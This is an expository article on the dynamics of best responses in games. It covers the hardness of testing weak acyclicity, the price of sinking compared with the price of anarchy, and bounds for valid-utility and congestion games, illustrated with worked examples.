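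The same game settles the second question. From every profile, even one that corresponds to no proper stage of a computation, the players have improving moves that lead into the regular rounds. The machine then halts or restarts, so every sink with more than one profile contains s. The game is therefore weakly acyclic exactly when the machine halts.

All these games have a pure equilibrium, in which the state player is at the halting state and the transition player is at Halt. This equilibrium exists whether or not the machine reaches it from s. Knowing a pure equilibrium of a game therefore does not make weak acyclicity easy to test.

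Only the clock player has a different weight, because the resource it shares with the transition player must cost the clock player 100 and the transition player nothing when either uses it alone. In the player-specific version, the clock player has the usual weight but a different cost function.

Anonymous games need another construction, because no payoff can depend on what a particular cell player does. The number of players who choose a certain strategy represents the machine's state, and another such number represents the head's position. To read a symbol, a group of players first copies the totals of cells containing 0, 1 and blank. The cell player at the head's position then switches to a strategy called "change". Comparing the new totals with the copied ones shows which symbol the cell contained.

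Internet routing can also simulate a computer. In *The Role of Routing Policies in the Internet*, Chiesa (2014) studies the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to tell each other about available routes. The absence of a route stands for 1 and its presence for 0, and small groups of networks act as logic gates. For memory and a clock, Chiesa uses two real configurations that had troubled network operators for over a decade. The difficulty therefore seems less likely to be a product of contrived payoffs, although a network with all these parts in the right arrangement is still a special case.

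### Long paths to a sink

Even in a game whose sinks are all pure equilibria, finding one can be hard. In one such game, each vertex of a weighted graph is a player who chooses one of two sides. A player's payoff is the total weight of the edges connecting them to players on the other side. The total weight of the edges between the two sides is a potential, since it rises by exactly what a player gains by switching sides. The game is therefore acyclic, and its equilibria are the divisions where no single player's switch would increase that total.

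*The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) summarises what is known about this problem. Finding such a division is PLS-complete, and improving paths can be exponentially long. Given a starting division and a number *k*, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether *k* moves can reach a solution. The long paths need large weights. If all the weights are whole numbers, each move raises the potential by at least 1, so no path has more moves than the sum of the weights. But adding digits to the weights lengthens the description only slightly while allowing many more moves.

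Goemans and colleagues proved in 2005 that finding a sink is PLS-complete for some valid-utility games. As a result, some of these games contain profiles from which even the shortest path of best-response moves to a sink is exponentially long, so no order of moves can avoid the delay.

The theorem covers only some valid-utility games. A problem in PLS must come with a quick way to recognise a solution, but Mirrokni and Skopalik later showed that deciding whether a profile is in a sink is PSPACE-hard for valid-utility games in general. Finding a sink may therefore be harder than the problems in PLS when the sinks are not all equilibria.

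Long paths also occur in games that model practical problems. In *Approximation Algorithms for Distributed and Selfish Agents*, his thesis, Mirrokni (2005) considers caches that each choose which files to store, within limits on storage and bandwidth. The cache with the lowest connection cost among those able to serve a request earns the profit from it. Such games may have no pure equilibrium, and Mirrokni proves that some have exponentially long walks of best responses.

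Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (2004) that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete for congestion games in general. But if the players choose routes through a network and all have the same origin and destination, a fast algorithm can find one. The algorithm need not follow the players' own moves, so it does not show that play itself would reach an equilibrium quickly.

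### What the results imply for one particular game

A hardness result rules out a fast method that is correct for every game in a class, unless complexity classes that most researchers think are different turn out to be the same. It doesn't show that any particular game is difficult, so the answer may still be easy to find for a congestion game that describes real traffic.

An NP-complete question can be hard to answer, but a "yes" always has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Fabrikant and colleagues, in their work on weakly acyclic games, point out that weak acyclicity has no such proof in general. Testing for it is PSPACE-complete in these classes of games, so if every weakly acyclic game in one of the classes had such a proof, NP would equal PSPACE. For the same reason, there is in general no such proof that a game is not weakly acyclic.

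Every weakly acyclic game has a weak potential, but with a quadrillion profiles, the potential can serve as such a certificate only if a compact formula gives its values. If every succinct weakly acyclic game had a potential with a compact formula, weak acyclicity would mean "there is a formula such that, at every profile that is not an equilibrium, some move raises its value". Questions of this form belong to a class that is contained in PSPACE and, like Π₃P in the previous section, is probably much smaller. Some weakly acyclic games therefore probably have no weak potential with a compact formula that a computer can evaluate quickly.

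These results led Fabrikant and colleagues to look for sufficient conditions, and proofs from a game's structure remain the best option when they apply. Milchtaich's theorem, for example, guarantees weak acyclicity for player-specific congestion games in which every player uses one resource. It doesn't conflict with the hardness result, because the transition player's strategies use many resources. Checking whether a game satisfies a narrower definition is therefore worthwhile before treating it as a general case of a hard class. A designer may also be able to change the rules so that it does. For example, Chiesa shows that questions about the stability of BGP become tractable if networks filter routes in a particular way.

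Results on random games may not apply to large games that have short descriptions. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) describes earlier work by Amiet and colleagues, who proved that in large random games with many players, best-response play in random order very probably reaches a pure equilibrium if there is one. But a table of independent random payoffs has no short description. A congestion game with 50 players derives all its payoffs from perhaps a thousand numbers, and it is not guaranteed to behave like a game with 50 quadrillion independent payoffs.

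### What a simulation can show

Simulating play requires only the description of the game, because a program can calculate payoffs as it needs them. If a simulated run of best responses reaches a profile where no player can gain by deviating alone, that profile is a pure equilibrium, and the run is a path to it from the starting profile and from every profile along the way.

A run that has not stopped is much harder to interpret. In the game built from a Turing machine, a counter with 50 binary digits can keep the machine running for more than 2⁵⁰ steps before it halts or restarts. Simulating them at a million rounds per second would take about 36 years, and until then a run that will end in an equilibrium may look the same as one that never will. If play returns to an earlier profile, the game has a cycle, but play might still be able to leave it.

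If a thousand runs from random starting profiles all reach an equilibrium, this suggests that failure is rare under this way of choosing starting points and moves. If as many as 0.3% of runs failed, there would be only about a 5% chance of a thousand successes in a row. The successes do not show that the game is weakly acyclic. With 50 players and two strategies each, 0.3% of the profiles is more than three trillion. If a sink of a million profiles had no arcs leading into it from outside, a thousand random starts would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

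Hakim and colleagues used simulation to estimate how often a noisy model of learning ends in each sink. They tested random games with 2 to 12 players and 2 to 12 strategies per player, and treated an estimate as settled when it came within 1% of its value at the end of the experiment. This was roughly the accuracy they could achieve on a laptop. The criterion only tests whether the estimate has stopped changing, so it would not reveal a sink that no run had found. They left simulating succinct games as an open problem.

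Simulation can sometimes prove that a game is not weakly acyclic. If a run seems to have settled into a small set of profiles, the program can stop choosing moves at random and list every profile reachable from the current one. If the complete list contains no pure equilibrium, the game has a sink with more than one profile. The program must follow every arc, including those for moves that the simulated players rarely make. The method works only when the list is short enough to finish.

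## Measuring what a sink costs the players as a group

Finding a game's sinks tells us where play ends, but not how well the players do there. Goemans and colleagues proposed a ratio called the price of sinking to measure this.

### Social value, the optimum and the two prices

The social value γ(s) is a number that measures how good profile s is for the group. It is usually the sum of the players' payoffs, but a designer may choose another measure, such as the lowest payoff any player receives. The optimum, OPT, is the highest social value of any profile, including profiles the players would never choose.

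The price of anarchy, which Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1999, is the optimal social value divided by the social value of the worst Nash equilibrium. A ratio of 1 means that the worst equilibrium is optimal, and a ratio of 3 means that it gives the group a third of the optimum. According to *Cities at Play* (2026), "anarchy" refers to every agent acting individually. Some papers consider only pure equilibria, while others also include mixed ones and use their expected social value. The two versions can give very different results.

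Roughgarden (2015) points out in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* that bounds on the price of anarchy are meaningful only if the players reach an equilibrium. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Algorithms and Economics of Networks* (2007) conclude that a large price of anarchy is a reason for central regulation, but a small one does not show that a system works well without coordination.

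The price of sinking replaces the worst equilibrium with the worst sink. If π_Q is the stationary distribution of the random walk on a sink Q, the social value of the sink is the walk's long-run average:

Γ(Q) = Σₛ π_Q(s) γ(s), summed over the profiles s in Q.

When γ measures social value, the price of sinking is OPT divided by the smallest Γ(Q) of any sink. When γ measures a cost, OPT is the lowest cost, and the price is the largest Γ(Q) divided by OPT. In both cases, a higher price means a greater loss. *Quality of Non-Convergent Best Response Processes in Multi-Agent Systems through Sink Equilibrium* (Konda, Chandan and Marden, 2024) inverts the ratio for social values, so its price is never above 1 and a lower price means a greater loss.

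### The calculation for the H, T, X game

For a game small enough to write out, the procedure is:

1. Find the sinks of the best-response graph.
2. On each sink, find the stationary distribution of the random best-response walk, with every player equally likely to be picked at each step.
3. Use it to average the social value over the sink's profiles.
4. Take the sink with the lowest average and divide the optimum by it.

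Let the social value in the H, T, X game be the sum of the two payoffs. The optimum is 6, at XX, which is one of the two sinks. The other sink is the four-profile loop, where the walk spends a quarter of its steps at each profile. At each profile in the loop, one player gets 2 and the other gets 0, so the average social value is 2. The price of sinking is therefore 6/2 = 3.

The only pure equilibrium is XX, so the price of anarchy over pure equilibria is 1. The game also has two mixed equilibria. In one, both players play H and T with probability 1/2 each, and the expected social value is 2. In the other, Row plays H, T and X with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4, and Column plays them with probabilities 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7. Each of Row's strategies then has an expected payoff of 6/7, and each of Column's 3/4, so neither player can gain by deviating. The expected social value is 6/7 + 3/4 = 45/28,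 or about 1.61, which is lower than in either sink.

| Measure | Worst outcome | Social value | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of anarchy, pure equilibria | XX | 6 | 1 |
| Price of sinking, better responses | XX | 6 | 1 |
| Price of sinking, best responses | The loop | 2 | 3 |
| Price of anarchy, mixed equilibria | All strategies mixed | 45/28 | 3.73 |

The price of sinking depends on the size of the payoffs, unlike the sinks. In the 2009 version of the game, which has the same graph, each profile in the loop has a social value of 1 and XX has a social value of 2, so the price of sinking is 2. If the social value were the lower of the two payoffs, the loop would have a social value of 0 and the price of sinking would be infinite.

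The price of sinking also does not account for how likely play is to end in the worst sink. If the H, T, X game starts at a random profile, play ends at XX with probability ⅓ and in the loop with probability ⅔. The expected long-run social value is then 10/3, and the optimum is only 1.8 times as high.

### How the measures compare

Every pure equilibrium is a sink by itself, so in any game with a pure equilibrium, the price of sinking is at least as high as the price of anarchy over pure equilibria. No such rule connects the price of sinking with the price of anarchy over mixed equilibria.

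In Shapley's game, for example, each player has an average payoff of 1.5 in the sink and an expected payoff of 1 in the Nash equilibrium. The highest total payoff in any profile is 3, so the price of sinking is 1 and the price of anarchy is 1.5.

Biggar and Shames describe a 2011 result by Kleinberg and colleagues about a game in which three players sit in a circle and each wants to choose differently from the player to their left. The game's only sink is a cycle of six strategy profiles. Depending on the payoffs, social value on the cycle can be arbitrarily higher than in the game's only Nash equilibrium.

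### A game whose price of anarchy hides the loss

Goemans and colleagues constructed a game with the opposite pattern. Each of *n* players has one responsible strategy and *n* irresponsible ones, numbered 1 to *n*. A responsible player always gets 1. Exactly one of the irresponsible players, if there are any, gets 2, and the others get 0. (Players may also do nothing, which pays 0.)

Mirrokni gives a rule for choosing the winner:

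1. List the irresponsible players in a fixed order, and let *k* be how many there are.
2. Add up the numbers of the strategies they chose.
3. Divide the total by *k* and take the remainder *r*. The player in position *r* + 1 on the list wins.

With two irresponsible players, this is Matching Pennies, where the first player wins if the total is even and the second wins if it is odd. For any *k*, the numbers from 1 to *n* include every possible remainder modulo *k*, so a player who knows what the others have chosen always has an irresponsible strategy that wins.

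The social value is again the sum of the payoffs. If everyone is responsible, it is *n*. If *k* players are irresponsible, the other *n* − *k* get 1 each and the winner gets 2, for a total of *n* − *k* + 2. The optimum is therefore *n* + 1, with exactly one irresponsible player, and each further irresponsible player lowers the total by 1.

A best response always yields a payoff of 2, while the responsible strategy yields 1. Each player is therefore irresponsible from their first turn on. Once everyone has had a turn, the social value is 2, even if play started at the optimum, where it is *n* + 1. The only sink consists of all the profiles in which every player is irresponsible, so the price of sinking is (*n* + 1)/2.

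The price of anarchy is close to 1. The game has no pure equilibrium, but in any mixed equilibrium each player has an expected payoff of at least 1, because the responsible strategy guarantees it. The social value is then at least *n*, and the price of anarchy is at most (*n* + 1)/*n*. With 100 players, this is 1.01, compared with a price of sinking of 50.5.

The price of sinking nearly doubles if the winner gets 1 + δ instead of 2, for some small positive δ. Irresponsible play is still always the best response. The optimum becomes *n* + δ and the sink is worth 1 + δ, so the price of sinking is (*n* + δ)/(1 + δ), which approaches *n* as δ approaches 0. The price of anarchy stays below 1 + δ/*n*, so the two measures can differ by a factor of almost *n*.

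### Why mixed equilibria miss the loss

Players know different things under the two measures. In the random walk, a player sees the others' current strategies and can work out which number wins. In a mixed equilibrium, a player knows only the probabilities, and any given irresponsible number wins in few of the possible cases. If all 100 players chose irresponsible numbers at random, each would win with probability 1/100 and have an expected payoff of 0.02. Any of them would do better with the responsible strategy, so in equilibrium most players behave responsibly. Goemans and colleagues regard this as misleading, because at every actual profile each player who is not already winning has a reason to choose an irresponsible strategy.

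The example also raises a doubt about the price of sinking. In the sink, 100 players share a total payoff of 2, an average of 0.02 each, although any of them could guarantee themselves 1 at every step by staying responsible. They stay in the sink only because they compare their options at the current profile and ignore how briefly a win lasts. The price of 50.5 is a sound forecast for players who react this way, but less so for players who keep track of their results.

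A two-player game from Konda and colleagues has the same feature. With one choice of its parameters, the payoffs are:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 0, ½ | 0, −½ |
| **Middle** | ½, 0 | 1, −2 | −2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | −½, 0 | −2, 1 | 1, −2 |

Here the social value is a separate function, not the sum of the payoffs. It is 1 at Top–Left, ¾ at Top–Centre and Middle–Left, and 0 everywhere else. Best responses lead into the lower right corner and cycle there, so the only sink has a social value of 0. The price of sinking, taken as the optimum divided by the sink's value, is therefore infinite. In the only Nash equilibrium, Row plays Top with probability ⅔ and Middle with probability ⅓, while Column plays Left with probability ⅘ and Right with probability ⅕. The social value there is 11/15, so the price of anarchy is about 1.36. The players' own payoffs in the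 sink are again poor. Each averages −½, though Row could always get 0 by playing Top and Column could always get 0 by playing Left.

### The order of moves

The price of sinking also depends on who moves when. In 2011, Berger, Feldman and colleagues, in *Dynamic Inefficiency*, generalised the measure to other orders of play. For a given order, they take the average social value over an endless run of best responses from the worst starting profile, and compare it with the optimum. They studied three rules:

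- **Random walk:** each step picks a player uniformly at random. This gives the price of sinking.
- **Round robin:** the players take turns in a fixed order.
- **Best improvement:** the player who can improve by the largest factor moves next.

One of their games concerns a public facility on a line. Each player has an ideal location and reports a location, truthfully or not, and a planner puts the facility at the average of the reports. A player's cost is the squared distance from the facility to their ideal location, and the social cost is the average of these costs. The player whose turn it is can choose a report that moves the facility to their ideal location.

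Suppose that 99 players want the facility at 0 and one wants it at 1. The optimal location is 0.01, where the social cost is 0.0099. The social cost is 0.01 with the facility at 0 and 0.99 with it at 1. Under the random walk or round robin, the lone player has 1% of the turns, so the facility is at 1 for 1% of the time. The average cost is 0.0198, exactly twice the optimum. Under best improvement, only the lone player can gain when the facility is at 0, and only the other 99 can gain when it is at 1, so the facility moves between 0 and 1 at every step. The average cost is then 0.5, about 50 times the optimum.

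Changing how the random walk picks players has the same effect. If it picks only from players who can gain, as some later papers assume, the facility also moves at every step, and the ratio rises from 2 to about 50 although the possible moves are the same.

In another game, based on Harold Hotelling's 1929 model of competition, the comparison is reversed. Three sellers choose positions on a line and each customer goes to the nearest seller. The social value is the number of customers of the least successful seller. Here best improvement does well and the other two rules do badly. The third game concerns jobs that choose machines, and its social cost is the time at which the last machine finishes. Berger and colleagues found the following:

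| Game | Random walk | Round robin | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility, *n* players | Exactly 2 | Exactly 2 | Proportional to *n* |
| Three sellers, *n* positions | At least proportional to *n* | At least proportional to *n* | Below a fixed constant |
| Job scheduling, *n* jobs | At least proportional to log log *n* | At least proportional to *n* | At least proportional to √*n* |

In the scheduling game, each machine first runs the jobs for which it is most efficient compared with the other machines. Earlier work showed that the price of anarchy over pure equilibria grows at most logarithmically with the number of machines. Berger and colleagues use only five machines, so this bound stays fixed as they add jobs. A few jobs can never settle, and they keep disturbing one machine. Each of the other jobs is willing to run on that machine only if no lower-numbered job is there. Jobs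 enter the machine faster than they get turns to leave, so the average number waiting there grows with *n*.

This proves that the price of sinking has no upper limit even with a fixed number of machines. But log log *n* grows so slowly that it is only about 3 for a billion jobs (with natural logarithms), so the result does not show a large loss at realistic sizes. The loss under round robin grows much faster.

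A designer who controls the order of moves can use it to reduce the loss. *Coordination Mechanisms with Rank-Based Utilities* (Lavie and Tamir, 2025) studies games in which each job is a player that tries first to improve its rank in the finishing order and then to finish sooner. Take two jobs, *a* and *b*, that each need one hour, and two identical machines that both run *a* before *b*. If both jobs are on one machine, *b* moves to the other to tie with *a*. Then *a* joins *b*, because this pushes *b* into second place without delaying *a*. The last job finishes after two hours in half of the profiles and after one hour in the others. The average is 1½ hours and the optimum is one hour, so the price of sinking is 1.5.

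For *n* such jobs and *m* identical machines with the same priority list, Lavie and Tamir give a rule for choosing which job moves. When no pure equilibrium exists, the rule keeps the price of sinking down to 1 + 1/(2⌈*n*/*m*⌉), which is 1.05 for 20 jobs and two machines. But they also show that no constant bounds the price of sinking for two machines of different speeds.

Biggar and Shames conclude that there is not necessarily a standard way to assign probabilities to the arcs of a game's graph. They make an exception for best responses in two-player games, where each sink is a cycle and a walk that moves at every step must visit all the cycle's profiles equally often. The visits are no longer equal if players can stay put on a turn and one player has more turns than the other. In the loop of the H, T, X game, giving Row three times as many turns as Column raises Row's average payoff from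 1 to 1½ and lowers Column's to ½. The price of sinking stays at 3 only because the total payoff is the same at all four profiles.

### Ties and short-sighted players

Berger and colleagues assume that every best response is unique, so ties do not arise. Konda and colleagues let a player with several best responses choose each with equal probability, including the current strategy if it is one of them. Goemans and colleagues allow an arbitrary choice, which can leave the price of sinking undetermined.

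In the earlier game where Row has strategies H, T and Z, how players handle ties affects the price as well as the equivalence with weak acyclicity. The highest social value is 3, at the equilibrium Zh, and the four profiles of the Matching Pennies loop each have a social value of 2. If players move only when they gain, Zh is the only sink and the price is 1. If they choose among all their best replies with equal probability, play spends a third of its time at Zh, so the average social value is 7/3 and the price is 9/7, or about 1.29. If Row always chooses H when H and Z are equally good, play never stays at Zh and the price is 1.5.

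Short-sightedness matters even without ties. In the H, T, X game, if Row looked just one reply ahead, Row would take the smaller gain at HT and play would leave the loop for XX, eliminating the whole loss behind the price of 3. Mirrokni's suggested alternative name for the measure, "price of myopia", describes this dependence more clearly.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledged the limits of assuming myopic play. They noted that even simple, realistic examples of far-sighted play are hard to find, but they expected their mathematical techniques to be useful there too. They also saw no obvious justification for giving players unequal chances to move.

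Mirrokni mentions that a sink could be valued by its worst profile instead of by an average over the sink. This would make any guarantee stronger but harder to prove, and in the example with two jobs it would raise the price of sinking from 1.5 to 2. Mirrokni chose the average because it is closely related to how quickly random best responses reach profiles with a good social value.

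## Bounding the price of sinking for whole classes of games

Calculating a game's price of sinking requires knowing its sinks, which may be impossible to find in a large game. Goemans and colleagues avoided this problem by proving bounds for whole classes of games without identifying any sinks.

The main task is to show that, for every profile s, if one randomly chosen player makes a best response, the expected social value afterwards is at least some amount that depends only on γ(s) and the optimum. The next step is to average this inequality over a sink's stationary distribution. One more move leaves that distribution unchanged, so the average social value is the same before and after the move, and the result is an inequality for the long-run average social value.

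### Valid-utility games

The method is easiest to follow in valid-utility games, which Adrian Vetta introduced in 2002. A strategy in such a game is a set of items, such as sites for a depot, and a player may also choose the empty set, which means doing nothing. The function γ gives a social value to every collection of items, even one that the players could not choose. The game must meet three conditions:

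- Submodularity: adding an item never lowers γ, and an item never adds more to a larger collection than to a smaller one inside it.
- The Vickrey condition: a player's payoff is at least the amount by which γ would fall if that player did nothing.
- The cake condition: the players' payoffs add up to no more than γ.

*Price of Anarchy* (Safari, 2005) illustrates submodularity with grocery stores. A new store benefits a town that has none far more than a town that has hundreds.

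Facility location is one example. Each firm decides where to open a depot, and each customer buys from the firm that can deliver most cheaply. Suppose a customer values a delivery at 10, and firms A and B can deliver at costs of 2 and 5. A delivers, creating a social value of 8. A can charge up to 5 before B undercuts it, so A earns 3, B earns nothing and the customer keeps the other 5. Without A, B would deliver and the social value would be 5. A's profit therefore equals the 3 it adds, which satisfies the Vickrey condition. Total profit is also 3, which is less than 8 and so satisfies the cake condition. A's depot adds less with B in place than the 8 it would add without B.

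### Why the price is at most n + 1

Let o be an optimal profile, and let sⁱ be the profile that results from s when player *i* makes a best response.

1. Player *i* could have switched to oᵢ, so the best response pays at least as much as oᵢ would. By the Vickrey condition, that is at least the amount that oᵢ adds to the social value when the others play s₋ᵢ.
2. Now imagine that the players add their strategies in o to the collection s one after another, without giving up any items. By submodularity, oᵢ adds no more here than it did in step 1, because more items are already in place.
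3. Together these additions raise the social value from γ(s) to at least OPT, because the final collection contains all of o. The best-response payoffs therefore satisfy Σᵢ uᵢ(sⁱ) ≥ OPT − γ(s).
4. No payoff is negative, since doing nothing never raises γ. By the cake condition, γ(sⁱ) is then at least uᵢ(sⁱ). Each player moves with probability 1/*n*, so the expected social value after one random move is at least (OPT − γ(s))/*n*.
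5. Averaging over a sink Q gives Γ(Q) ≥ (OPT − Γ(Q))/*n*, and therefore Γ(Q) ≥ OPT/(*n* + 1).

The price of sinking is therefore at most *n* + 1. The guarantee also applies long before play reaches a sink. If the expected value at some point in play is below OPT/(*n* + 1), then by step 4 it is at least OPT/(*n* + 1) one move later.

The proof assumes that the players are equally likely to move only in step 4. If they are not, and the least likely player has probability *p* of moving at each step, the same argument gives a bound of 1 + 1/*p*.

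Vetta had proved that the price of anarchy in these games is at most 2, even for mixed equilibria. For pure equilibria, this follows from step 3. No best response improves on an equilibrium s, so each uᵢ(sⁱ) equals uᵢ(s), and the cake condition limits the sum of these payoffs to γ(s). Then γ(s) ≥ OPT − γ(s), so the equilibrium is worth at least half the optimum. This argument does not extend to sinks, because the *n* payoffs in step 3 may then belong to *n* different profiles, and the cake condition only limits the sum of payoffs within a single profile.

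The game of responsible and irresponsible players from the previous section shows that this can cause a loss. Each irresponsible player can win the prize on their turn, but only one player holds it at a time. Mirrokni checks that the game is valid-utility. The first irresponsible player adds the prize to the social value and later ones add nothing, so γ is submodular. A player who leaves lowers γ by the prize only if no one else is irresponsible, in which case that player was receiving the whole prize. The payoffs add up to γ. Since the price of sinking in this game can be arbitrarily close to *n*, no bound below *n* holds for the whole class, and *n* + 1 is nearly the best possible.

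Safari writes that the price of sinking in valid-utility games always lies between *n* and *n* + 1, but this range applies to the worst game in the class. Many valid-utility games have a much lower price of sinking.

### Basic-utility games

A valid-utility game is a basic-utility game if every player's payoff equals what that player adds to the social value, as in the depot example. Not all valid-utility games have this property. For example, if two firms split a market worth 10, each gets 5 but adds nothing to the social value, because the other would serve the whole market alone.

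When a player in a basic-utility game switches strategy, the social value γ changes by exactly as much as that player's own payoff. The social value is therefore a potential function, every sink is a pure equilibrium if players move only when they gain, and the price of sinking is at most 2.

The expected social value also approaches half the optimum quickly. After one random best response, the expected rise in γ is the average gain of the possible movers, which is at least (OPT − 2γ(s))/*n* by step 3 and the cake condition. Each move therefore multiplies the expected shortfall from OPT/2 by at most 1 − 2/*n*. Even if play starts at a social value of zero, the expected value is at least 49% of the optimum after 2*n* random moves, an average of two per player.

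Goemans and colleagues also give a version that holds with high probability but requires an extra factor of log *n* in the number of moves. It relies on best responses never lowering γ in these games, so play that reaches a good social value keeps it.

### Routing traffic that cannot be split

In the second class that Goemans and colleagues studied, each player sends a fixed amount of traffic through a network along a single route of their choice. The delay on a link is a polynomial of degree at most *d* in the link's total load, and it never falls as the load grows. A player's cost is their traffic times the total delay along their route, and the social cost is the sum of the players' costs.

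If all delays are linear, such a game always has a pure equilibrium. Quadratic delays are enough to break this. Using an optimisation program, Goemans and colleagues found an example with two players, who send 1 and 2 units from Start to End through a network with two intermediate points, A and B:

| Link | Delay at load *x* |
|---|---|
| Start to A | 3*x*² |
| Start to B | *x* + 33 |
| A to B | 6*x*² |
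| A to End | *x*² + 44 |
| B to End | 13*x* |
| Start to End | 47*x* |

There are four routes: direct, through A, through B, and through A and then B. The only sink is this cycle of four profiles:

| Player 1's route | Player 2's route | Costs | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A | 47, 120 | Player 1 switches to A and B, for 46 |
| A and B | A | 46, 150 | Player 2 switches to B, for 148 |
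| A and B | B | 48, 148 | Player 1 switches to direct, for 47 |
| Direct | B | 47, 122 | Player 2 switches to A, for 120 |

At each profile exactly one player wants to move, so a random walk visits all four equally often. The total costs are 167, 196, 196 and 169, which average 182. The lowest total in the game is 167, so the price of sinking is 182/167, or about 1.09, a small loss even though play never settles.

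### The three lemmas and the bound

To bound the price for every such network, Goemans and colleagues prove three lemmas:

- Harm to others: when a player changes route, the other players' total cost rises by at most *d* times the mover's new cost. On a link with delay *x*ᵈ, for example, the extra delay for the traffic already there costs at most *d* times what the mover pays on that link.
- Limited rises: one random best response raises the expected social cost by a factor of at most 1 + *d*/*n*.
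- Falls from a high cost: if the social cost is above a certain multiple of the optimum, one random best response lowers its expected value by a factor of at least 1 − 1/(2*n*). The multiple grows in proportion to 2²ᵈ(*d* + 1)²ᵈ⁺² at most.

The limited-rise lemma follows from the harm lemma because a best response never raises the mover's own cost. The proof of the third lemma uses the sum of the costs that each player would have after a best response made alone. If this sum is less than 1/(2(*d* + 1)) of the current social cost, a move on average lowers the mover's cost by more than it raises the other players' costs, so the expected social cost falls. Otherwise, the players cannot lower their costs much on average, even by switching to their routes in the optimum. Goemans and colleagues show that this happens only if the current social cost is already within the stated multiple of the optimal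 cost.

In the long run, the rises below the threshold must balance the falls above it. A rise is at most *d*/*n* of the current cost, and a fall is at least 1/(2*n*) of it, so the average cost cannot exceed 2*d* + 1 times the threshold. The price of sinking is therefore at most a constant times 2²ᵈ*d*²ᵈ⁺³.

This bound does not depend on the number of players, unlike the one for valid-utility games, but it grows very quickly with the degree. For *d* = 2 it is 2,048 times a constant, while the two-player network has a price of sinking of 1.09. The corresponding upper bound on the price of anarchy is a constant times 2ᵈ*d*ᵈ⁺¹, which is 32 times a constant for *d* = 2. Both bounds apply to any weighted congestion game with such delays, because the proofs do not rely on strategies being paths.

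### Linear delays

For linear delays, a more careful version of the third lemma gives a threshold of 23.32 times the optimum, and multiplying by 2*d* + 1 = 3 gives 69.96. Starting from a social cost of C, the expected cost falls to at most 70 times the optimum after a number of random best responses proportional to *n* log(C/OPT). With 100 players and an initial cost 1,000 times the optimum, the inequalities in the proof give about 2,000 moves, or 20 per player.

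Averaging over the sink directly, without treating high and low costs separately, can give a much smaller constant. Let L be the current social cost and B the sum of each player's cost after switching alone to a best response. By the harm lemma, the expected change in social cost after one random move is at most (2B − L)/*n*. Comparing the best responses with the optimal routes, as Goemans and colleagues do, gives B ≤ √(L · OPT) + OPT. The average change over a sink is zero, so the average *x* of L/OPT satisfies *x* ≤ 2√*x* + 2, which means *x* is at most 4 + 2√3, or about 7.46.

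No upper bound below 2.618 can hold for every network with linear delays. Safari describes a four-player network with a pure equilibrium that costs 18.9 in total, while the optimum costs 7.2. The ratio is 2.618, which is also the exact price of anarchy for linear delays. If indifferent players stay put, this equilibrium is a sink, so the worst-case price of sinking for linear delays lies between 2.618 and 7.46.

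### Good outcomes can come long before equilibrium

These results contrast with the exponentially long best-response paths to equilibrium that Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar found in congestion games. Even in such a game, random best responses can bring the expected cost within a constant factor of the optimum after a few turns per player. Someone who runs a network may care more about this shorter time than about the time to reach equilibrium.

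The guarantee depends on the random order of moves. *Fast Convergence to Nearly Optimal Solutions in Potential Games*, by Awerbuch, Azar and colleagues, proves that it fails for exact best responses if an adversary chooses the order. The paper restores fast progress by assuming that players move only when they can cut their own cost by more than a fixed fraction α. In the two-player network above, every gain in the cycle is between 1.3% and 2.1%, so players who ignored gains below 3% would stop at once.

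The main result covers congestion games in which one more user multiplies the delay on a resource by at most a fixed factor. An adversary may choose the order of moves, as long as every player gets a chance to move within every T steps. For small α, the social cost then comes close to the optimum times the price of anarchy within a polynomial number of moves. For weighted congestion games with linear delays, this bound is the optimum times 2.618 plus an arbitrarily small amount.

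The argument is simplest when the player who can save the most always moves next. Let Δ be the sum of what each player could save by a best response if the others kept their strategies, and let β be the price of anarchy. In these games, the social cost is at most β · OPT + 2Δ. If Δ is less than a small share δ of the social cost, that cost is already close to β · OPT. Otherwise, one of the *n* players can save at least δ/*n* of the social cost, and that player's move lowers the potential by at least the same proportion. The number of such moves is therefore at most proportional to *n*/δ times the logarithm of the ratio between the initial and the lowest potential.

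Even players who ignore small gains may take exponentially long to stop moving. Awerbuch and colleagues cite Skopalik and Vöcking, who found congestion games in which some profiles are exponentially many moves away from any approximate equilibrium, meaning a profile where no player can make more than a small proportional saving.

Christodoulou, Mirrokni and Sidiropoulos measured progress in potential games by rounds, in which every player gets a turn. As Awerbuch and colleagues summarise their results, congestion games with linear delays can have a social cost of order *n* times the optimum after one round, and the cost may exceed the optimum by a factor that grows with *n* after any fixed number of rounds. In the cut game, players choose sides to maximise the weight of their connections to the other side. Exact best responses in this game can take exponentially long to come within a constant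 factor of the optimum, but one round is enough if players ignore gains below a fixed proportion.

Market-sharing games, in which players who serve the same market split its value equally, do better after one round. Mirrokni proves that the social value is then at least 1/(2Hₙ + 1) of the optimum, where Hₙ = 1 + ½ + … + 1/*n*. For 100 players, this bound is about 9%.

Mirrokni also gives an example that reaches only 1/Hₙ of the optimum, or 19% for 100 players. Market *j* is worth slightly less than *n*/*j*, and player *i* can serve either market 1 or one of the markets from *i* onwards. The players start outside all markets and move in numerical order. When player *i* moves, a share of market 1 is worth slightly more than market *i*, so every player chooses market 1. In the optimum, each player serves a different market.

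Lavie and Tamir's 2025 scheduling bound from the previous section also depends on the order of moves. Their rule fixes who moves next, so in a given game only the starting profile and the way players break ties can vary. Their price of sinking is the worst case over these and over every game in the class.

### Agents with imperfect information

Engineers designing robot teams or sensor networks can often give every agent the social value as its goal. Best responses then settle at a pure equilibrium, but they may not if the agents have different information. *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy* (2026) reports simulations in which agents choose among shared resources and may be unable to observe some of the other agents. About 5.85% of the 77,364 problems had no pure equilibrium, so best responses could never settle.

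Konda and colleagues looked for guarantees in such cases. They started from smoothness, a standard tool for bounding the price of anarchy. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, at every profile s,

Σᵢ [uᵢ(s) − uᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≤ μγ(s) − λOPT.

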